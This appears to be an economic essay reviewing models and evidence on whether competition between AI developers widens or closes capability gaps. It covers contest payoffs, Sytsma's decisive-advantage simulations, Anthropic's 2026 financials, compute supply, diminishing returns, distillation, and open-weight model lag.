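Sharing the market reduces revenue for both developers, but only the follower gets a lower return from improving its model, because prices fall as the two models become more alike. Beyond a capability of about 57, improving reduces the follower's revenue. The leader has more reason to improve than a monopolist would, because a wider lead lets it charge more.

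As long as the same developer stays ahead, the two developers' capabilities are strategic complements, meaning that progress by either one raises the other's return to capability. If the leader's capability rises from 100 to 200 while the follower's stays at 50, the follower's gain from one more unit rises from 0.05 to 0.17, because it has more room to improve without starting a price war. In a contest for a fixed prize, the leader's progress would instead discourage the follower. However, having a leader in the market at all cuts the follower's return to at most a quarter of a monopolist's.

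These figures leave out that a follower might also try to overtake the leader. Gui and Dai could solve only numerically for the capabilities developers choose. In their model, only one developer survives in a small market. In a medium-sized market, competition makes the developers more sensitive to energy costs, and at least one limits itself to what renewable power can supply. In a large market, profit margins are high enough that both keep scaling up with fossil power. In an example based on US data, both do so once frontier capability is worth more than $170.5 billion.

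### Is AI spending a prisoner's dilemma?

Investors often describe the AI race as a game in which every company has to spend. Eiswert (2026), in *Why the AI capex cycle is built to persist*, an article for the investment company T. Rowe Price, calls aggressive investment "the dominant strategy regardless of competitor behavior". 龙玥, in *从“囚徒困境”到“反身性”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes a Cornell Capital Group report that makes a similar argument under the name "AI Prisoner's Dilemma". A company can dominate the market if it invests heavily while its rivals do not, but it may not survive if it holds back while they invest.

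In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by investing whether or not its rival invests, but both are better off if both hold back than if both invest. A company can invest or share a calm market if its rivals hold back, and it can join an expensive race or fall behind if they invest. Cornell Capital's argument instead compares dominating the market with being driven out of it, which is not enough to establish a prisoner's dilemma.

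The contest with equal prizes can meet all three conditions. Let V = 100 and r = 1, and suppose each developer can buy only 10 or 25 chips. The table shows one developer's expected profit.

| | Rival buys 10 | Rival buys 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer buys 10 | 40 | 19 |
| Developer buys 25 | 46 | 25 |

Buying 25 chips is better in both columns, yet both developers would earn more if both bought 10. This result depends on the options. If the choice is between 25 and 50 chips, a developer does better with 25 whatever its rival does. When developers can choose any amount, the best amount depends on what the rival spends. If heavy spending were best whatever rivals did, fear of a rival's spending could not be the reason for it.

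The dilemma also disappears if the prizes are unequal enough. With prizes of 160 and 40, the stronger developer does better with 25 chips and the weaker one with 10, whatever the other buys. The stronger then earns about 89, more than the 70 it would earn if both bought 10, so it has no reason to want an agreement limiting both to 10.

Other models also lack some of the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Hao and Merrill model a monopolist, which has no rival. *The Power Game* shows that two tied developers cannot both stop training, but it does not show whether a developer should keep spending once its rival is far ahead. In the release game of Zhang and colleagues, both developers would profit from fewer releases, but at some release costs neither has a dominant strategy. Customers would lose if the developers agreed to release less often, so a dilemma for developers is not necessarily one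 for society.

In Gan's model, the companies would jointly do better at a slower common pace, but if all slowed down, each would gain by speeding up again. A company's best speed can still depend on what its rivals do. Companies that interact repeatedly may also be able to hold back together, because each can punish the other for speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that this is harder when there is a long delay between developing and deploying a capability, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

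Some evidence suggests that profits fall when rivals invest at the same time. Cornell Capital points to the telecom boom of the 1990s, when companies put more than $500 billion into networks but used less than 5% of the fiber they had laid. Many went bankrupt, while later internet companies benefited from cheap bandwidth. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that fears about AI spending helped reduce the value of the Nasdaq 100 by $1 trillion in October 2026, although investors may have been as worried about demand for AI as about the effects of competition.

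Combined capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Apple rose from about $227 billion in 2024 to $391 billion in 2025, according to the Wallstreetcn article, but this growth does not show which game the companies are playing. Budgets would rise together in a prisoner's dilemma with a growing prize, if they were strategic complements, or if each company saw the same growth in demand and ignored its rivals. To tell these cases apart, one would need to see how a company changes its plans after a rival's budget rises for reasons that do not affect the company's own business.

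## Can a lead in capability and compute feed on itself?

A developer with a better model wins customers and spends their payments on chips. Investors who see its revenue growing may pay for even more chips. The developer trains its next model on some of these chips, and if that model extends its lead, the cycle repeats. Complementarity adds to the reward, because each chip brings in more revenue when it runs the better model. AI that speeds up research would help the developer turn chips into a better model.

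A capability lead grows through this loop only if the extra compute it brings produces a larger lead. Figures from earlier sections allow a rough test. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer 0.3 units of capability ahead of a rival sells about 2.3 times as much at equal prices. Suppose it also trains with 2.3 times as much compute. Each year, frontier capability has risen by about one unit while training compute has grown fivefold and algorithms have become three times as efficient, which together equal a fifteenfold increase in compute. At that rate, 2.3 times the compute is worth about 0.3 units, so the lead stays about the same. If the rival raises enough outside money to cut the compute advantage to 1.5 times, that advantage is worth only 0.15 units, and the lead halves.

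The estimate could be too high or too low. It is based on OpenRouter's customers, who switch models easily, and the loop would be weaker where customers switch more slowly. It also assumes that developers share all algorithmic progress, but a leader that kept its discoveries secret could stay ahead for longer.

### When leaders invest more than followers

Athey and Schmutzler (2001), in *Investment and market dominance*, worked out when a firm with lower costs or higher quality invests at least as much as its rivals. They call this "weak increasing dominance". It holds for firms that consider only current profits if three conditions are met:

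- A rival's investment does not raise the firm's return to investing.
- A rival's stronger position does not raise that return either.
- A stronger position of its own raises the firm's return to investing by at least as much as it raises the cost of investing a little more.

The firms must also be identical except for their positions, and the equilibrium must be unique in a certain sense. If a firm invests in several things at once, those things must be complements, as capability and compute plausibly are. The leader then invests at least as much as its rivals in each of them.

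The conditions often hold because a leader sells more units and earns more on each one. Suppose two firms sell the same service at a price of 20 − x − y, where x and y are their outputs. The leader's unit cost is 8 and the follower's is 9, so they earn profits of 18.8 and 11.1. The leader would earn another 6.2 by cutting its unit cost by 1, while the follower would earn only another 4.9 by making the same cut. If the cut costs 5, only the leader makes it, and its market share rises from 57% to 63%.

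The third condition fails if improvements cost the leader much more than the follower. For example, if the cut costs the leader 6.5 and the follower 4.5, only the follower makes it. Athey and Schmutzler expect this where a leader has used up the easy improvements. It can also happen with a radically new technology, because old expertise then helps little and the follower improves more for the same money.

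Locked-in customers can also hold a leader back. In a model by Beggs and Klemperer that Athey and Schmutzler discuss, a firm with many such customers loses more revenue when it cuts its price, so it competes less hard for new ones.

Far-sighted firms may invest partly to influence what their rivals do later, and with more than two firms this can overturn the result. It is more likely to hold if firms fix their plans in advance. AI developers sign chip contracts years ahead, but they adjust prices and research budgets as they go.

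A leader that invests more may still not gain market share. If the cut in the example costs 4, both firms make it, and the leader's share falls from 56.5% to 56.0% because the market grows by the same amount for each. If the firms' positions also erode quickly, their shares can even out although the leader invests more every year.

In the logit model of the AI market, all three conditions hold while every developer has less than half the market and improvements cost each of them the same. A developer with a 40% share then gains 50% more from a small improvement than one with 20%. But if two developers share the whole market, they gain equally, however far apart they are. A leader therefore has the strongest incentive to invest more than its rivals when it has several of them.

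### Three gaps that feed each other

Whether a gap keeps growing also depends on how fast it closes by itself. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, models this for two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, in a world where AI can do all human work. Let x be the technology gap, z the gap in how widely each bloc deploys AI, and h the gap in hardware. Each is the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so zero means parity. They change over time as follows:

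dx/dt = φ + λ_x·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λ_z·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λ_h·h

The first term in each equation is a temporary head start. The λ terms give each gap's effect on its own growth, and a negative λ means that the gap closes by itself. Deployment improves technology at the rate β because developers learn from use, and better technology spreads deployment at the rate ρ. If deployment gets ahead of hardware, τ slows it down. Finally, μ is the rate at which the income gap, y, turns into more hardware. (None of these letters has its meaning from earlier sections.)

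The simplest case has plentiful hardware and capital that adjusts quickly. Once the head start is over, the technology and deployment gaps shrink if

λ_x + λ_z < 0 and λ_x·λ_z > β·ρ

With both λ's at −0.2, the threshold for β·ρ is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the gaps halve about every seven years. If both are 0.3, the product is 0.09 and the gaps double about every seven years, which turns a 1.5-fold lead into a 2.25-fold one. Each gap would close on its own in this example, but the lead grows because the gaps in technology and deployment widen each other faster than they close.

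The appendix to Sytsma's report confirms that these two gaps decide the outcome when hardware is plentiful, because hardware and capital are then affected by these gaps but don't affect them. It also gives conditions for the other three cases. If every gap tends to close by itself, those conditions simplify to the thresholds in this table.

| | Plentiful hardware | Hardware limits deployment |
|---|---|---|
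| Capital adjusts fast | Gaps grow if β·ρ > λ_x·λ_z | Gaps grow if β·μ > λ_x·(λ_h + μ) |
| Capital adjusts slowly | Same threshold, but income gaps widen more slowly | Same threshold, but income gaps widen more slowly |

When hardware is scarce, the leader has to buy chips with its income before it can deploy more AI. Suppose λ_x and λ_h are both −0.2. Gaps then grow once β exceeds 0.2 if μ is 0.1, 0.6 if μ is 0.05, or 3.8 if μ is 0.01. The last threshold is far above the highest value of β that Sytsma considers. Scarce chips therefore keep the gaps from growing only if the leader reinvests little of its income.

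### Half the runs end in a 100-fold gap

Nobody knows the values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years in each run. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either fast or slowly. On average, gaps shrank in 21% of runs and grew in the other 79%. In 51% of all runs, the leader's income became at least 100 times the follower's.

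| Head start | Capital | Gaps shrink | Gaps grow, income ratio below 100 | Income ratio reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer head start makes extreme gaps more common but hardly changes how often gaps shrink. A gap can also reinforce itself for decades and remain modest. In the runs where gaps grew without reaching 100-fold, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's after 20 years.

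The share of growing gaps is high largely because λ_x ranges from −0.30 to 0.50. In about 62% of draws λ_x is positive, which means that a technology gap widens by itself, as it might if AI automated AI research. Gaps then always grow eventually, whatever the other values are. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ_x. Another 80 reached that gap mainly by reinvesting income in hardware, and two through the feedback between technology and deployment alone.

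About 1,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a negative λ_x, meaning that technology gaps close by themselves. By that estimate, about 5% of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 78% of the rest. For readers who expect technology gaps to close by themselves, the relevant figure is therefore 5% rather than the 51% for all runs.

Feedback between technology and deployment rarely produced extreme gaps by itself, although its threshold is easy to pass. With both λ's at −0.2, and β and ρ drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, βρ exceeds the threshold of 0.04 about 83% of the time. But as the leader deployed more AI, it usually ran short of hardware, and its lead then depended on how much income it reinvested.

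The upper limit for λ_x is also doubtful. Sytsma derives it from an estimate that automated research could make software progress four times as fast, and assumes that an eighth of the extra progress becomes a lasting advantage, which gives about 0.5 log points a year. But λ_x multiplies the existing gap, so it produces this rate only when the leader is about 2.7 times ahead. At larger gaps, the leader in the model pulls away faster than the estimate supports.

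### What a follower can do

Sytsma reran the trajectories that had reached a 100-fold gap and let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's chips and slows its research. Under "ecosystem containment", it limits where the leader can deploy AI, for example through standards and procurement rules. The table shows how often each response prevented a 100-fold gap within the 20 years.

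| Response | Positive λ_x | Negative λ_x |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

Even when strong denial failed to prevent the 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years if λ_x was positive and 6.9 years if λ_x was negative. The follower also has longer to act when λ_x is negative. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median time to a 100-fold gap of about 10 years when technology gaps widen by themselves and 14.5 years when they do not.

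When λ_x is positive, strong denial prevents about a quarter of the extreme gaps if the follower starts early, twice as many as if it starts when the gap is already fivefold. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength, but the evidence for this is weaker when λ_x is negative. In that case, tripling the strength of denial raises its success rate from 30% to 93%, while strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points.

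The poor results with a positive λ_x also depend on how much Sytsma lets the follower do. Strong denial lowers λ_x by only 0.06, which leaves it positive in most of these runs. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would do better, though a follower might not be able to carry it out.

### What if AI cannot replace all labor?

Sytsma assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labor, so each additional AI worker adds as much as the last. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and still finds that decisive advantages are possible, reasoning that the need for human labor matters less as AI does more of the work.

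Deploying more AI labor can keep raising a leader's income substantially only if the elasticity of substitution between human and AI labor is above 1. Suppose AI labor grows from 10 times human labor to 100 times. Total effective labor rises 9.2-fold under perfect substitution and 7-fold with an elasticity of 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, it rises by only 9%, because the tasks that need people limit the total. A leader could then deploy far more AI than a follower and gain little income from it. The leader could still widen its lead if its technology also made human labor more productive, as a technology gap does in the model.

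### From blocs of countries to companies

The conditions for growth also apply to companies, because they depend only on how strongly the gaps in capability and compute widen each other and how fast the gaps close. But the parameter values don't carry over, and two differences between companies and blocs strengthen the loop. First, companies can spend a larger share of their income on compute. The blocs in Sytsma's model put between 0.3% and 10% of their income into AI hardware, while Anthropic spent more than half its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, nearly $10 billion by Epoch AI's estimate. Second, companies compete for the same customers, so a better model can directly reduce a rival's deployment.

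Other differences weaken it. A company that is behind can raise money from investors instead of relying on its own income, and it can rent chips, sometimes from a rival, as Anthropic does from SpaceX. Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Sytsma's results on denial hardly apply, since a company cannot impose export controls. On the other hand, a company needs only enough revenue from the work its AI can do to pay for the next round of chips, not AI that can do all human work.

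### The loop in Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to the company's amended filing for its stock market listing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). But quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, and costs grew faster than revenue.

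| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic blames the loss mainly on its expensive short-term compute. It also booked $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss is weak evidence about whether a lead in capability and compute can feed on itself.

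The adjusted margin, which excludes these charges and stock-based pay, is more informative. It implies that $5.4 billion of additional revenue brought only about $0.3 billion of additional profit. The cost of short-term compute is part of the reason, and rising costs of this kind can violate Athey and Schmutzler's third condition. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts also reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million.

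Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity of its own. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue and six times the $146.6 billion it had in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Williams (2026) estimates in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the compute spending.

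These commitments also allow the loop to run in reverse. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay for the compute, but its customers can leave at any time. If a rival's model drew many of them away, Anthropic would have less money for training while its bills stayed the same.

Customers have paid for most of the loop so far. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The investors' money probably also helped by persuading suppliers that the company could honor contracts many times larger than its revenue.

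### A follower that caught up

Anthropic built this business while spending only a little over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But Epoch AI found in early 2026 that after each company reached $1 billion in annualized revenue, Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year and OpenAI's grew 3.4-fold. By then, Anthropic's growth had already slowed to sevenfold a year.

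Spending on compute followed revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of close to $40 billion, while OpenAI had planned to spend about $50 billion for the year.

OpenAI's early lead in revenue and compute did not reinforce itself enough to keep Anthropic from catching up. Investors did not automatically favor the larger spender either. Axios reported in April that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened after its heavy spending on compute, while Anthropic had gained a reputation for discipline. This is consistent with a loop that begins with capability, because Anthropic's models were popular before it had enough chips to meet demand.

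### How much compute is left to buy

A developer can turn revenue into chips only if someone will sell or rent them. Epoch AI estimates how much compute the five leading developers used at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The last column compares this with the about 16 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were in operation worldwide, assuming chips take three months to install.

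| Developer | H100 equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% |
| SpaceX | 0.62 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | 38% |

The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain, because their parent companies also use chips for other purposes. DeepMind may have had between 1 million and 2.5 million. Even so, the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to smaller developers, openly available models, recommendation systems and other uses.

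OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore increase their compute faster than the total supply grows for a while by outbidding other users. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch AI considers the two companies the most likely cause of a roughly 30% rise in chip rental prices in early 2026.

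Once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, their use can grow only as fast as the total supply. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

A chip shortage would slow the leader's growth, but it could still widen the lead, because any extra chips the leader bought would largely be ones its rivals would otherwise have bought. Sytsma's model leaves out this effect because each bloc builds its own hardware and neither can buy up the other's supply.

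## Do diminishing returns and copying close the gap?

A leader can outspend its rivals every year and still see them catch up. Each extra chip improves its model less than the last one, while its rivals gain from cheaper hardware, better algorithms and anything they can copy. Gundlach and colleagues argue that under current training methods, diminishing returns alone are enough for rivals to catch up. They predict that "meek" models, trained on small budgets, will approach the performance of the best.

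### A growing compute gap and a shrinking loss gap

The argument starts from the scaling law loss = E + A·C^(−b), where C is now effective compute, meaning operations adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Two developers start with the same amount, C₀. Progress in hardware and algorithms multiplies the effective compute that a fixed budget buys by g each year, and both developers benefit. The leader also multiplies its budget by i each year, while the follower's budget stays the same. After t years, the follower's loss exceeds the leader's by

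A·C₀^(−b) · [g^(−bt) − (gi)^(−bt)]

The second term, the leader's, shrinks faster, so a gap opens at first. But both terms approach zero, because no amount of compute brings the loss below the floor E. Once the leader is near the floor, it has little left to gain, and the follower narrows the gap.

Gundlach and colleagues set b at 0.155, g at 3.92 and i at 3.57, and give both developers $1,000 to start with. Their formula then yields these figures:

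| Year | Leader's budget | Follower's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 5 | $581,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $338 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 15 | $196 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.034 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years. By year 15, the leader spends almost 200 million times as much as the follower for an advantage of 0.034. A smaller exponent delays the peak. With the exponent of 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020, the peak comes after about nine years.

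Measured in time, however, the follower falls further behind. It reaches the leader's year-5 loss in year 9.7 and the leader's year-10 loss in year 19.3. The argument therefore implies that the difference between their models will matter less, if a small difference in loss means a small difference in what the models can do, but it doesn't imply that followers will match each new model sooner.

Diminishing returns may not close the gap. Gundlach and colleagues note that only a small part of human text involves arithmetic, so a model can gain an important skill while its average loss hardly changes. Their law also describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of text. Developers now train models on data the models generate and on tasks the models learn by trial and error, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the result extends to those methods.

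Their data give stronger evidence of convergence for people who use models than for developers who train them. On a test of exam-style questions, the best model costing $0.50–$1 per million tokens came much closer to the best model at any price. When they compared models by size, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow.

### Fixed tasks and longer tasks

*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a sequel by the same research group, finds that whether the gap closes depends on how one measures capability. It calls a metric "meek" if the gap between two developers eventually vanishes, no matter how much faster one developer's compute grows than the other's, and "mighty" if some gap remains.

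Every metric with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. A metric without one can also be meek, but only if it grows extremely slowly. Among metrics that grow smoothly enough, those that grow more slowly than log log C, where C is effective compute, are meek and the rest are mighty. For example, if the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year and the follower's 3.92-fold, the ratio of the logarithms of their compute approaches 1.93. The difference in log log C therefore approaches 0.66, so the gap never closes.

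The same improvement can narrow the gap between two models on a bounded metric and widen it on an unbounded one. Suppose again that a mistake at any step ruins a task, and that the leader's error rate is 0.1% per step, a tenth of the follower's 1%. The leader then completes a ten-step task 99% of the time and the follower 90%. If both error rates fall a hundredfold, the success rates become 99.99% and 99.9%, which are almost equal. But the longest task that each model completes half the time grows from 693 steps to about 69,300 for the leader, and from 69 to about 6,930 for the follower. The success rate cannot exceed 100%, while the possible task length is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate and has no upper limit.

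*Two AI Metrics Diverged* applies this to METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. The leader and follower both start at GPT-4's level in March 2023, and only the leader's budget grows, tripling each year. The table is calculated from the paper's constants.

| Years after GPT-4 | Task length at 50% success, leader | Task length at 50% success, follower | Success on one-hour tasks, leader | Success on one-hour tasks, follower |
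|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 0.4 hours | 51% | 29% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 6 | 123 hours | 4.9 hours | 98% | 80% |
| 8 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.97% | 97% |

The dates are only illustrative because the calculation assumes the leader's task length doubles every seven months, and real progress has since been faster. The leader's advantage on one-hour tasks rises to 33 percentage points and then falls to 3, while its advantage in task length grows from a factor of 3 to more than 200.

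Which column matters depends on the customer. A programmer who checks an agent's work every hour will eventually see little difference between the models, while one who wants to hand over the longest possible project will always prefer the leading model. Chess is an example of the first case. Engines keep improving, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so hardly anyone needs a stronger engine to beat people.

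Some rewards go to whoever is ahead, however small the lead. For example, a leader can keep winning contracts for the best-performing model even as the absolute gap shrinks towards zero. The logit model of market share is an intermediate case. Market share there depends on the difference between two developers' capability indexes, so a leader's sales advantage lasts only if the index behaves like task length rather than a test score.

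The compute gap may also be temporary if customers pay only for bounded improvements. Revenue would eventually stop covering the cost of ever larger training runs, and leaders would have to stop scaling so much faster than everyone else.

### Cheaper access, higher performance

The idea that better algorithms help both sides predates this debate. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, adapted it from a 2020 paper by Tucker and colleagues about the efficient use of data. They describe two effects of progress in hardware and algorithms:

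- The access effect makes a given level of performance cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.
- The performance effect makes a given budget go further, including the budget of whoever spends the most.

Suppose a leader uses 100 units of compute and a follower uses 1, and efficiency then improves tenfold for both. The follower now needs only 10 units, instead of 100, to match the leader's old model. But the leader's 100 units now do what 1,000 did before, so the leader still has 100 times the follower's effective compute. If performance rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the gap in performance is unchanged too. If performance has a ceiling, the gap shrinks.

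Pilz and colleagues therefore expected capabilities to spread while the largest spenders kept discovering new ones first. They also expected leaders to extend their advantage by raising their budgets and keeping their algorithms secret. OpenAI published the architecture and methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

Later evidence supports the first part well. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have repeatedly matched the best closed models within a year, but closed models have still tended to reach each new level first. The AI newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because, by the time an open model makes a task very cheap, the best closed models can do something more valuable.

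The evidence fits less well with the expectation that leaders would pull further ahead. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 55 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Willison. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 53. On this measure, a follower had passed two of the largest spenders, although not the leader. Moonshot released the model's weights soon afterwards.

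### What followers can copy

Access to better algorithms explains only part of this, because followers can also learn directly from the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. That figure is realistic, as Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A technique narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

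Inventing better methods probably does not pass this test. Scarce compute encourages small developers to try risky ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek has produced several important ones. But testing ideas takes chips, and the leaders can pay researchers more. Early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. Some innovations also save more compute at larger scale, which favors whoever trains the largest models.

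Copying methods works better. Followers can reconstruct them from publications, hear about them from other researchers, or hire people who know them. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, several rivals built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its version, R1, with about a tenth of the compute used to train o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

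Copying still takes time. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for a training run. Leaders can also learn from open-weight developers by reading their publications and hiring their staff. Copying has not replaced research, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Pilz and colleagues warn, however, that a competitor or a government might steal a model's parameters, which would give it the finished model without any training.

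A follower can gain part of a finished model's ability through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. It can do this legally or against the developer's wishes. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into an existing model with 32 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 73% on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 80%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 29%. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this kind of distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

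Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold, and can save far more on a narrow ability. A distilled model may do well on popular benchmarks and worse elsewhere. Developers still have to run large-scale trial-and-error training to get strong reasoning on many kinds of task. Distillation depends on access to a stronger model, so it cannot by itself put a follower in front. A leader can also limit it by keeping its best model private.

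None of these methods supplies the chips to serve customers. In the example where revenue equals quality × chips, a leader with quality 2 and 100 chips earns 200, while a follower with quality 1 and 10 chips earns 10. If the follower copies its way to quality 2, it earns 20, a tenth of the leader's revenue. However, each of its chips now brings in twice as much revenue, so successful copying gives it a stronger reason to buy more.

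### When competition leads to convergence

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, derive conditions under which rivals' performance converges. In their model, developers repeatedly invest in several capabilities, such as coding and mathematics, to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible. All gaps disappear in the long run under two conditions:

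- The return to further investment falls towards zero as a developer's total investment grows.
- Developers improve most where they are furthest behind, by at least a fixed fraction of the gap in each period.

The first condition is necessary because a leader that keeps improving can stay ahead of a follower that keeps catching up. Suppose a follower makes up 20% of its gap each period while the leader improves by 10 points. The gap then settles at 50 points, where the follower also gains 10 points each period. The gap closes completely only if the leader's improvements shrink toward zero.

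Raman and colleagues also show what would produce the second condition. A developer that is behind must still have effective ways to improve, and more of them the further behind it is. Every capability must count in the comparisons, and the cost of additional investment must not rise too steeply.

In the model, it is hard for a leader to escape diminishing returns. No developer can win more than 100% of comparisons, so none will spend more than a fixed amount per period. Actual developers, however, have multiplied their budgets every year. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, exponential growth in compute improves capability at a steady rate.

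Raman and colleagues' evidence comes from LM Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. When a developer was 10 points further behind in a category, its next model improved by 4.8 points more in that category. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the 10th, 20th and 50th models shrank by 53%, 61% and 66%, and the number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons.

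This is substantial convergence on one kind of test. The votes may miss differences on difficult work, because voters cannot tell which model is stronger if both answer their question well. The data also do not show that competition caused the convergence, since copying and shared algorithms would produce the same pattern.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models give another view of the gap, because most of their developers have much less compute than the leaders. Researchers usually measure the lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis's index, and *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public benchmarks with eight that have secret questions. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from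 just four months ago* reports hacking tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

| Measure | Lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, 2026 | 2–3.5 months |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Hacking, AI Security Institute, 2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 |
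| Hacking, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The most recent estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot, so plentiful compute does not guarantee a small lag, though Amazon may not have been aiming for the frontier.

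The trend is unclear, and one strong model can quickly change the measured lag. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag was longest, at almost ten months, when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. In the comparison of public and private benchmarks, it was shortest around the release of R1 a month later.

Effective compute at the frontier has been growing about fifteenfold a year, counting both larger training runs and better algorithms. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same algorithms would be roughly ten months behind. A four-month lag corresponds to only a 2.5-fold difference in effective compute, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be making up the remaining factor of about four in other ways. That agrees with Epoch AI's guess that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold.

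On private benchmarks, however, followers lag by eight to ten months, which corresponds to a factor of 6 to 10, so they would have made up little or none of the tenfold disadvantage. Some of the apparent catch-up may therefore come from training models to do well on well-known tests. The calculation also ignores that companies may hold back finished models for months, which would make followers look closer than they are.

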